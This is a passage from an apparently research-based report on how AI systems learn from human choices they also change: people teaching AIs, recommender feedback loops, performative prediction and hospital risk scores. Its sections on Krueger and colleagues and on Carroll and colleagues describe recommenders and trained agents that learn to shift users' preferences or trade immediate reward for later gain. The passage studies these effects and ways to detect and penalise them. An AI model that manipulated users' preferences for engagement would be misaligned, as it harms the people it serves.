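Ana could avoid the confusion by telling the system, "I refuse $3 to teach you, but I would take it otherwise." *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people convey their preferences better through choices or in writing. The 267 participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, knowing that an AI would learn from these choices and later decide for them. They then wrote instructions for an AI, and finally made 13 new choices themselves. One version of the AI was given only the first set of choices, and another only the instructions.

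The AI given the person's choices predicted 74% of new choices correctly, compared with 71% for the one given the written instructions (p < 0.001) and 65% for one given no information about the person. Two of the more informative choices were enough to match the written instructions. The instructions did worse mainly because of what people wrote in them. Instructions that an AI wrote from the same choices raised accuracy to 73%. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' instructions.

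Individual results varied widely around the average. Choices worked better for 46% of the participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Choices had the biggest advantage for people whose decisions broke the standard economic rules for choosing between gambles, perhaps because such preferences are hard to put into words. Participants were not significantly better than guessing at telling which method suited them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate AI to act for them.

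These results don't rule out a training shift in choices made for an AI. Participants knew that an AI was learning from their first set of choices, but the researchers did not tell them that the second set would test the AI, so that they would choose what they preferred instead of trying to agree with it. The second set is therefore closer to baseline behaviour. But the 26% of predictions that were wrong could reflect a training shift, inconsistent choices or the AI's limits, and the experiment had no group that made the first choices without knowing about the AI. A standard economic model that used the same choices did about as well as the AI, predicting 75% correctly.

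The lottery task also gave people little reason to distort their choices. Their first set of choices earned them nothing directly and mattered only because the AI would use it to choose for them, so the best way to teach the AI was to choose what they wanted. In the ultimatum game, people have to give up money to teach the AI, which will then make them offers instead of choosing for them.

If a system has both choices and instructions, someone has to decide which should take priority. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Ana's explanation of why she refuses $3 might therefore affect one assistant's advice more than another's.

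### Instructing people to fit the model

Developers can also try to get people to answer in the way the system assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with people who compared short routes in a delivery game. The paper cites the St. Louis experiments as evidence that raters sometimes override their own judgment to instil norms in a system.

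Their study concerns a different ambiguity, which is whether someone who prefers one route to another is judging the points it collected or the quality of the decisions. A winning lottery ticket, for example, has a better result than a losing one, even though buying either may have been a mistake. A system that assumes people use one standard will infer the wrong preferences from those who use the other.

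The researchers tried three ways to get people to use a particular standard. Showing the relevant score for each route worked for both standards (p < 0.01), but a developer could do this only if they already knew what the system was supposed to learn. Teaching people to calculate the score also worked for both, with ten participants per group. The third method changed only the question, with nine people per group. Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards the points standard (p < 0.05), but asking about "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, one question significantly shifted answers towards a standard the researchers had not intended.

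Answers that fit a model better did not always help the system learn the game's true rewards. People trained to judge routes by points gave answers that matched the points model well, but a system learned the true rewards less well from them than from people with no such training. The researchers attribute this to another identification problem, in which different sets of rewards can explain the same comparisons of points.

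A similar approach with Ana would be to ask whether she would take $3 if nothing were learning from her, and then whether an AI ought to offer $3. Her first answer would give her baseline choice, and the second would let her say separately what she wants to teach the AI. Nobody seems to have tested this in the ultimatum game. It relies on people being able to set the teaching aside, but the former trainers in St. Louis kept refusing low offers after hearing that no AI was learning.

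### Correction by a comparison group

The most direct correction compares choices about the same offers by people who know about the training and by a randomly selected group who don't. If everyone were like Ana, the uninformed group would have a threshold of $2.73 and the informed group $3.18. The first threshold gives α = 0.6, and the second then gives v = 1, with no need to change the stakes.

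The main assumption is that the comparison group doesn't suspect that a machine is learning. That condition is easier to meet in a short experiment than on a social network, where many users already believe that one is.

A comparison group also shows only the average shift. Suppose half the population is like Ana and half is like Ben. When their choices train an AI, everyone refuses $3, but in the comparison group half accept it. The comparison shows that training accounts for half of the refusals, but not which ones. Accepting is worth 0.6 to people like Ana and −0.5 to people like Ben, so the average is 0.05. Advising everyone to accept would therefore be slightly better on average than advising everyone to refuse, but it would be wrong for the half who are like Ben.

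To learn about individuals, researchers could observe the same people when they are training an AI and when they are not. The baseline without training has to come first, because people's choices can stay changed after the training ends. Researchers can't repeat this baseline later, because participants will then know about the training.

There is a serious ethical objection to not telling people what their choices are for. They might refuse to take part, or choose differently, if they knew, and a company that hides this takes the decision away from them. The researchers in St. Louis avoided the problem because the control group's choices did not train an AI. A company that uses a comparison group to correct its system does not avoid it, because it is learning from that group too, if only about the average.

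The system's operator could ask people to join a study, explain its purpose later, and then let them withdraw their data. This is more honest, but people who agree may differ from other users, and an invitation to an unexplained study may make them suspicious. The objection to withholding the purpose is stronger for a doctor's treatment decisions than for song choices, because patients also have an interest in how a hospital uses the records.

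### Correction by randomised instructions

Another method is to tell everyone about the training but randomly vary how much their choices will count. Suppose the company tells some people that their choices will have full weight in training and tells others that theirs will have half. If Ana's v falls from 1 to 0.5, her threshold falls from $3.18 to $2.95. Extending the line to a weight of zero gives $2.73, her baseline threshold, even though everyone in the experiment knew about the training. The instructions involve no deception as long as the company uses the weights it announces.

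This method requires each person's choices and the instruction they received. Its main assumption is that the value of teaching changes in proportion to the announced weight. If people respond mostly to whether the AI is learning at all, halving the weight might reduce v only to 0.9. The threshold would then be $3.14, and the line would give a baseline of $3.09, which is far too high. The St. Louis experiments give some reason to worry about this, because people refused about as many low offers when only strangers would meet the AI as when they would meet it themselves. Many people also skip such notices, so the instructions would have to be hard to miss.

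A company could go all the way to zero by exempting some choices and marking them clearly, as a private mode does. Each person would then make both kinds of choice, so the company could tell Ana from Ben. It would need their permission to use the exempt choices even to measure the shift, or its promise to exempt them would be false. Habit is again a problem, because someone who has just refused $3 in order to teach the AI may also refuse $3 when the next choice is exempt.

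### Correction by a teaching term

Developers can account for teaching without a new experiment by adding a term for it, like v in the example, to the model that interprets the choices. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic model has a more detailed term. It adds κ (kappa) times the increase in the learner's belief in the right answer to the person's points from the game. If κ is 0, the person is literal. If κ is 10 and a step raises the learner's belief from 0.3 to 0.5, the step is worth an extra 2 points, enough to justify crossing one dangerous tile.

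To estimate such a term, developers need choices from situations where teaching and baseline preferences would lead people to choose differently, which they can get, for example, by varying the stakes. The main assumption is that the term describes teaching correctly. Milli and Dragan's κ rewards people for conveying the truth about the game, so it would not fit Ana, whose lesson is about how the AI should behave. With the wrong term, developers can mistake a real dislike of unfairness for teaching, or the reverse.

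Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's choices better than another model and still be worse at inferring their goals. In a version of their example, three people with goal A and six with goal B choose between three paths. Two of the A group take path 1 and one takes path 2, while two of the B group take path 2 and four take path 3. One model predicts these proportions exactly, while another wrongly predicts that most of the B group will take path 2.

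The first model predicts paths better. But only path 2 leaves any doubt about the goal, and the first model gives that path the same probability, one third, under both goals. If the system also wrongly assumes that both goals are equally common, the first model gives each goal a probability of one half after path 2. The second model gives goal B a probability of two thirds, which happens to be right because its error about the paths cancels the error about how common the goals are.

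Ana and Ben's case shows the problem even more simply, because both explanations perfectly predict every choice at $10 but lead to opposite advice about $3. Developers should therefore test a teaching term on choices people make when no AI is learning from them. This requires some baseline data, so the term can reduce the need for a comparison group but not eliminate it.

### Correction by keeping records

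The easiest measure is to store with each choice what the person had been told. A useful record would include the wording of the notice, whether the person opened it, any on-screen reminders and, for paid raters, the guidelines and the exact question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a related case for auditing because the conditions in which people rate answers may systematically change their ratings, and the trained model may retain the effect.

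Records of what people were told supply the information needed for the other corrections. A company that knows when it changed its notice can compare choices before and after, provided nothing else changed at the same time. The main assumption is that what people were told is a good guide to what they believed. Two people can read the same sentence and expect the AI to learn quite different things, so it would help to ask a sample of people what effect they thought their choices would have. Companies need to start keeping these records early, because they can rarely reconstruct the information for old data.

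All four corrections assume that each person has a stable baseline preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that many of the ratings used to train chat assistants reflect one, especially on questions of value, where people may make up an answer on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If Ana would accept $3 on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday with no AI involved, a single α describes her badly, whatever v is. Asking the same baseline question twice would show how much of the difference between training and baseline is ordinary inconsistency.

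## How recommender systems change the behaviour they learn from

The corrections for teaching compare people's choices with a baseline, but a recommender system can change that baseline because it determines what people see before they choose.

### What users see, choose and want

Recommendations can change which items users see, which of those they choose, and what they want. Suppose a film service shows a viewer ten titles every evening, three of them dramas. She likes all kinds of film equally, so she picks a drama 30% of the time. The service then starts promoting dramas, and the share of her picks that are dramas rises to 50%.

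The table gives three possible explanations. "Pull" is her chance of picking a particular drama divided by her chance of picking a particular film of another kind. With three dramas, seven other films and a pull of 2.33, the share of her picks that are dramas is 3 × 2.33 / (3 × 2.33 + 7) = 50%.

| What the promotion changed | Dramas among the ten titles | Pull of each drama | Share of drama | Share after the promotion ends |
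|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 | 1 | 30% | – |
| Supply: the service shows more dramas | 5 | 1 | 50% | 30% |
| Choice: dramas get the largest pictures | 3 | 2.33 | 50% | 30% |
| Taste: she has come to like drama more | 3 | 2.33 | 50% | 50% |

If the service records only what she watches, it can't tell these explanations apart. If it also records which titles it showed, it can recognise a change in supply. To distinguish the effect of larger pictures from a change in taste, it has to end the promotion, preferably for a random group of viewers, and see whether they return to 30%. Viewers who don't return may have changed their taste, but they may also have formed a habit or subscribed to a drama channel. Real promotions probably work in several of these ways at once.

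Research on political videos has the same difficulty. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that researchers who only observe viewers can easily mistake those who already agreed with a video for those it persuaded.

A comparison group like the one in the ultimatum game would not reveal the problem, because nobody has told the viewer that an AI is learning from her. Both the 30% and the 50% are baseline behaviour, in two different situations. Even the exogeneity assumption can hold, since she reacts to each drama as before if only the supply changed. In that case, the service's only mistake is to treat the 50% as a measure of her taste.

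### A feedback loop that ends in a correct prediction

Let θ (theta) be the service's estimate of how often the viewer will watch drama. The higher the estimate, the more heavily the service promotes drama, and she watches it at a rate of

0.3 + 0.4θ.

Before any promotion, she watches drama 30% of the time, so the first estimate is 0.3. Promotion at that level raises her rate to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. The service retrains on the new data and sets θ to 0.42, which raises her rate to 0.468. Further rounds give 0.487 and 0.495, and the estimate approaches 0.5. If the first estimate were 0.9 instead, the next two would be 0.66 and 0.564, and the estimate would again approach 0.5.

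With an estimate of 0.5, the service predicts that she will choose drama half the time, and she does. The prediction therefore passes an accuracy test, and retraining on more data doesn't change the estimate. But without promotion, she would still watch drama only 30% of the time.

Once the estimate has settled, we cannot tell from the log how much of her viewing the service causes. A rate of 0.5 at θ = 0.5 fits the formula 0.3 + 0.4θ, but it also fits a viewer who watches drama half the time whatever the service does. The same kind of identification problem arose with Ana and Ben in the ultimatum game. The records from the earlier rounds help a little, because her rate rose with the promotion, but a growing fondness for drama could produce the same pattern.

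The service can solve the problem by varying the promotion at random. Suppose it sets θ to 0.4 for a random half of a large group of similar viewers and to 0.6 for the other half. The first half watch drama 46% of the time and the second half 54%. Raising θ by 0.2 therefore raises the rate by 0.08, a slope of 0.4, and extending the line back to θ = 0 gives a rate of 0.3 without promotion. This assumes that the effect is linear down to θ = 0. Including some viewers who get no promotion would avoid the assumption, but the service would give up whatever it hoped to gain from promoting drama to them.

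Loops of this kind can also involve many users at once, when a ranking favours what others have already clicked on. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) models such rankings, with some parameters taken from experiments with people. In this model, rewarding engagement makes the extremes more prominent.

### Performative prediction

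*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such feedback loops. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people live with that model. In the film example, D(θ) is a drama with probability 0.3 + 0.4θ and another film otherwise. A loss ℓ measures the error of each prediction. With squared loss it is (y − θ)², where y is 1 if the viewer picks a drama and 0 if she doesn't. The performative risk is the average loss of a model on the data it brings about:

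PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if, on the data produced by deploying it, no other model would have a lower loss. Retraining on that data then leaves the model unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data produced by deploying that same model.

For the viewer above, both points are 0.5, but that depends on the numbers. The table adds three other viewers.

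| How often the viewer picks drama | Stable estimate | Average squared error there | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.4θ | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250, at θ = 0.5 |
| 0.2 + 0.4θ | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.200, at θ = 0 |
| 0.4 + 0.4θ | 0.67 | 0.222 | 0.200, at θ = 1 |
| 0.2 + 0.6θ | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.200, at θ = 0 or θ = 1 |

The viewer whose chance of choosing drama is 0.4 + 0.4θ watches it 40% of the time if the service does not promote it. If the service predicts that she will always choose drama and promotes it to match, she chooses it 80% of the time, so the prediction is wrong one time in five, an error of 0.2. The stable estimate of 0.67 matches how often she chooses drama, but its error is larger because her individual choices are harder to predict when she picks drama two times in three. A service designed only to minimise its errors would therefore do better by making her tastes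 look more one-sided than they are.

For the viewer with 0.2 + 0.6θ, retraining leads to the value of θ with the highest error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes the same possibility in general terms and argues that stability doesn't guarantee good predictions in such cases.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The symbols have the following meanings:

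- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by some amount, the distributions they bring about differ by at most ε times that amount. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.
- β (beta) limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.
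- γ (gamma) is the minimum curvature of the loss. The larger it is, the more steeply the loss rises on either side of the best model.

The slope of the squared loss is 2(θ − y), which changes by 2 whenever θ or y changes by 1, so β and γ are both 2 and γ/β is 1. The first viewer has ε = 0.4, which is below 1, so the condition holds. After each round of retraining, the distance to the stable point is at most εβ/γ = 0.4 times what it was before. The theorem guarantees that an estimate starting at 0.3 is within 0.01 of the stable point after five rounds, and in this example it takes four.

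Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app predicts a traffic jam on a road, and all the drivers avoid it. The app then learns that the road is clear and sends everyone back, which causes the jam it first predicted. A small change in the prediction reverses the outcome, so no finite ε describes the drivers' reaction.

The theory also shows that the stable and optimal points are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when the data change by one unit. For the viewer with 0.2 + 0.4θ, L is 1 and the limit is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.33. If recommendations have little influence, ε is small and ordinary retraining does nearly as well as any method could.

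Later research has mostly focused on making retraining settle faster or in more situations. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes another method that avoids large changes between successive versions. These methods are designed to reach a stable point, which for the first viewer is still 0.5 and still includes the effect of promotion.

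The theory assumes that a model produces the same data whenever a company uses it. This assumption is reasonable when the model changes supply or the size of a picture, but a lasting change in taste violates it. If a year of promotion raised the first viewer's rate without promotion from 0.30 to 0.36, the stable estimate would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, and returning to the old model would not restore the old data.

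### When changing the user pays

A system rewarded for long-run engagement may learn ways to change the viewer, whereas one that only refits its estimate to the latest data doesn't search for them, because it takes those data as given.

Suppose someone clicks on 60% of the comedy clips she sees and 50% of the gossip clips. Every gossip clip she sees makes her 5 percentage points more likely to click on the next one, up to a maximum of 90%. A system that maximises only the chance of the next click always shows comedy and gets 12 clicks on average from 20 recommendations. If it showed only gossip, it would get slightly fewer clicks on the first two clips but 16.2 in all. A system trained to maximise total clicks would therefore learn to show her gossip, even if nobody designed it to change her taste.

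*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A news recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users like or who uses it. For instance, inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. Either change can raise the recommender's accuracy without improving its predictions about the original users. The shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted.

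A common safeguard is to train a system only for immediate results, which should keep it from learning to change users for later gain. Krueger and colleagues show that this safeguard can fail. In one test, a program repeatedly plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. A program trained only for the current round should defect, and ordinary versions nearly always did.

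The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many versions in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The programs often cooperated, giving up points in the current round to gain more in the next. Selection favoured versions that benefited from their own earlier moves, although none was trained to plan ahead. The problem also appeared without this selection. In three out of five runs, programs trained with a common learning method cooperated 80–90% of the time.

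In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems that were right more than 60% of the time. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The simulated users always became more interested in whatever topic they were shown, so some change was guaranteed, and the meaningful result is how much population-based training added to it.

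Companies make a similar selection when they test several versions of a feed for a month and keep the one with the most engagement. Even if each version learned only to predict the next click, the company may keep the one that changed its users the most.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the systems between copies of the environment, so that no system could benefit from changes it had made. Moving them largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

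### Estimating preference shifts and penalising them

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies, before releasing a new algorithm, estimate how it would change users' preferences.

To estimate the change, the company needs records of what it showed people and what they chose. In the model, a list of numbers describes a user's preferences at each moment, and another list describes each item. The item's value to the user is the inner product of the two lists, as in matrix factorisation. The user is more likely to choose an item if its value is high or if there are many items like it on the screen. Including the effect of similar items lets the model separate supply from preference, much as "pull" did in the film example.

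A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the network is trained to make estimates that predict the choices users actually made. The company can then simulate a new recommendation algorithm. The algorithm picks a set of items, the network predicts the user's choice, and the software adds both to the history and repeats the process. After many steps, the simulated users' preferences show how the new algorithm might change those of real users.

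The next step is to choose a reference for judging which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues suggest two. One is the user's initial preferences, against which every change is suspect. The other is how the preferences would develop if the user saw random items, which the researchers call "natural preference shifts". They consider this an approximation to having no recommender, although random items can change people's tastes too. Whether either reference should be the standard is partly an ethical question.

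The company measures the departure from the reference by valuing the items a user chose under the new algorithm twice, once by the preferences the algorithm has produced and once by the reference preferences. In the gossip example, the user clicks 16.2 times, but at her initial rate she would have clicked on the same clips 10 times, so the departure is 6.2 clicks.

Finally, the company changes the algorithm to maximise the ordinary engagement score plus a weight times the items' value under the reference preferences. With her initial preferences as the only reference and a weight of 1, gossip scores 16.2 + 10 = 26.2 and comedy 12 + 12 = 24, so the system still shows gossip. With a weight of 3, gossip scores 46.2 and comedy 48. The system shows comedy only if the weight is above 2.1.

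Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. They compared algorithms trained for the next step with algorithms trained for long-run engagement, each with and without the penalty, and weighted both references equally. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated users. Rounding affects the sums.

| Algorithm | Engagement | Same choices valued by initial preferences | Same choices valued by preferences under random items | Sum |
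|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run algorithm without a penalty had the highest engagement, but it led users to choose items that had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. It also pushed most users towards the same few preferences. The algorithm trained for the next step did this too, though less strongly, so training only for the next step isn't enough to protect users.

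The penalty kept users much closer to both references. Carroll and colleagues say that it reduced engagement slightly, but for the long-run algorithm engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that few companies would consider slight. The improvement in the sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalised algorithms were trained to maximise it.

The researchers got these results by training and judging the algorithms with full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences change, which no company has. When they trained the long-run algorithms on users simulated by the neural network instead, the penalty still helped, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 without it. But the network's estimate for the algorithm without a penalty was 7.17, more than twice the true sum. A company relying on such estimates could rank the two algorithms correctly and still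 badly underestimate how much the worse one changes its users.

Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that an algorithm optimizing for the long run would do better by changing users' preferences. They also gave their method a known rule for how preferences lead to choices, and it still worked fairly well when they made that rule slightly wrong. Real people's tastes also depend on their friends, their work and what else they have read, and the researchers expect that modelling those tastes would need much more varied data.

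### Removing the incentive without removing the influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, want a system to have no reason to change users' preferences, so that designers don't have to decide which preferences are good. They use "delicate" to describe parts of the world, such as preferences, that are easy to do harm by manipulating and whose ideal state is hard to specify.

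In one example, a robot can take either of two paths to an ice cream. The long path earns it 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way, and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A robot with a path-specific objective scores each plan as if the person's position could not change. Pushing the person therefore gains nothing, and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short path.

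For a recommender, the objective counts the clicks its choices would get if users' preferences stayed fixed, or changed only as they would under some default such as random recommendations. The system is rewarded for finding things people like, but not for making them like what it shows. If the gossip reader's preferences are held fixed in the calculation, gossip gets 10 clicks and comedy gets 12, so the system shows comedy.

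Now suppose she clicks on 65% of gossip clips from the start. Gossip would get 13 clicks if her preferences stayed fixed, so the system shows it, and her click rate still climbs to 90%. The system changes her preferences even though it has no incentive to. Carroll and colleagues' penalty would not prevent this at any weight, because gossip scores higher under both her old and her new preferences. Their measure of departure would at least detect the change, since she clicks 17.25 times instead of 13.

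Farquhar and colleagues found the same limitation when they used the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues. Three versions of the objective slowed the change in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed interests somewhat, because the simulated users always came to like what they saw. The method is safe only if preferences are what the researchers call stable, meaning that a system that isn't optimised to change them is unlikely to do harm. They note that this is hard to prove.

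The objective also requires an estimate of how preferences would develop under the default. Experiments alone cannot generally provide this estimate beyond a single step, so designers need a model of users or an assumption such as "no change". With this approach, designers do not have to decide which tastes are good, but they still have to estimate or assume how the system affects people's tastes.

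### Field experiments on YouTube and X

How much this matters depends on how strongly real recommendations influence people. Most of the recent evidence concerns politics. Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in the United States, most of them on a website that looked like YouTube and used real videos and recommendations. In the first three experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, one group saw three recommendations on the same side of the issue as that video and one on the other side, while a second group saw two of each. Participants watched for about 23 minutes on average.

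Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. Picking at random from the same menus would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the change in what was recommended is enough to explain these results. In all groups, liberals and conservatives also chose videos on their own side 4 to 5 points more often than if they had picked at random, presumably because of views they already held.

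Attitudes hardly moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the differences between slanted and balanced recommendations were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment. The studies could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth experiment, where people watched a fixed series of videos, it made no difference whether the videos became more extreme.

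Liu and colleagues point out that 23 minutes is long compared with most experiments on persuasion, but it is too short to show what happens over months or years. Their recommendations also did not adapt to each person's viewing history, so the experiments tested the effect of slanted recommendations rather than a complete feedback loop.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer effect on attitudes. The experiment used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups saw their usual order. The experiment lasted ten days, with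 changes to the feed on the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it.

Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to rate their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees cooler than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare these shifts with about three years of change in American attitudes, but both are small on a 100-point scale and both intervals come close to zero. Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

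The reordering changed people's attitudes but had no significant effect on how long they used X or how often they liked or reposted. On the YouTube-like site, recommendations changed behaviour but had little effect on attitudes. A company that looked only at its logs could therefore miss its influence on people's views in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the whole algorithm for longer. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for an average of seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, negative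 views of Ukraine's president were 7.4 percentage points more common. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. One reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following these accounts after the switch, so their chronological feed still showed the activists' posts. This helps to explain why an earlier study that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes. It also helps to explain why a company can't find out what people would have done without its recommendations just by turning them off.

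The two groups also differed before the experiment began. X showed the algorithmic feed by default, and only 24% of participants had chosen the chronological one. People who change the default may react differently to an algorithm, which could explain some of the difference between the effects of switching it on and switching it off.

Other research measures only what a service offers. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, used automated accounts to collect more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. Accounts that had started with Republican content received systematically different recommendations from those that had started with Democratic content. Automated accounts have no opinions to change, so the study can't show how the recommendations affect people's views.

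Political attitudes are also a poor guide to tastes in films or music. People hold many of them firmly and hear about politics from other sources, whereas someone may have no opinion about a musical genre until a service plays it. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X study works, suggests that even within politics, opinions on current issues shift more quickly than party loyalties. Tastes might therefore shift more easily than the attitudes in these experiments, but none of the experiments tested this.

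A film service could test whether promotion changes viewers' tastes or only what they are shown. It would promote drama to a random half of its new viewers for six months, then show everyone the same menu with no promotion. If both halves soon watched equally little drama, the promotion had worked by making dramas more available and prominent. A difference that lasted for months would suggest a change in taste, provided that subscriptions and saved lists were not still putting dramas in front of the viewers who had seen the promotion.

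## How decision-support systems alter the decisions they learn from

A hospital that uses an AI to warn doctors of danger has a more serious version of the film service's problem. The doctors act on the warnings, and their actions change the records that the next version of the AI learns from.

### When a successful alert makes patients look safe

Suppose 100 patients show the same warning sign, and 40 of them would deteriorate without treatment. A model trained on past cases puts their risk at 40%. The hospital's software alerts doctors whenever the predicted risk is above 30%, so the doctors treat all 100 patients, and only 20 deteriorate. The hospital then retrains the model on the new records.

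| The model learns from | Predicted risk | Alert | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without alerts | 40% | Yes | 20 of 100 |
| Patients with alerts | 20% | No | 40 of 100 |
| Patients without alerts again | 40% | Yes | 20 of 100 |

The retrained model's 20% is the correct risk for these patients when doctors receive alerts about them. But to decide whether to send an alert, the hospital needs to know the risk without one, which is still 40%. It should also know the risk with treatment, because an alert doesn't help a patient if treatment can't lower that 40%.

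Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse what happens when a hospital repeatedly replaces a risk score with one trained on the latest data. If doctors intervene more when the score is higher, the scores can swing between two values, as in the table, or settle at a value that reflects their own effect on patients' outcomes. Suppose doctors respond gradually, so that the share of patients who deteriorate is 40% minus half the score. A score of 40% leads to a rate of 20%, which becomes the next score and leads to a rate of 30%, and later rounds approach 26.7%. The score is then accurate, but about 27 patients in 100 deteriorate, compared with 20 when doctors saw the original score.

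Scotland's health service has had to consider this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts who will need emergency hospital care within a year and that family doctors can look up for their patients. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built the fourth version from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when doctors already had access to the third. If high scores had led doctors to look after some patients more closely, the factors that raised those scores would look less dangerous in the new records than they were. The researchers identified this hazard but did not measure it. They suggest showing doctors the higher of the two versions' scores, which would be slightly less accurate. In the worked example, doctors would keep seeing 40%, even if a new vaccine had really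 made these patients safer.

The best estimates of the damage come from simulations. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems and varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. They compared models at the point where each caught 90% of the patients who would die. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, so doctors would get more false alarms.

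Using one model can also spoil the data for another. In the same simulations, a new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already introduced a model for predicting kidney injury. Doctors who prevent kidney injuries also prevent some deaths, so the usual signs of danger predict death less accurately.

Even a hospital that never retrains its model can misjudge the model's accuracy from patient records, and might abandon a model that is helping patients. In the worked example, 60 of the 100 patients would have stayed well without treatment, but 80 stay well when the alerts lead to treatment, so the model seems to raise more false alarms than it does. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with a published hospital model. The more often the model's alerts led to effective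 treatment, the less accurate it appeared, although its predictions had not changed.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

If doctors withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis, they make the prognosis more likely to come true. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. The next version of the model puts their chance at 0%. Even if better machines could now save some of these patients, the hospital's records would not show it.

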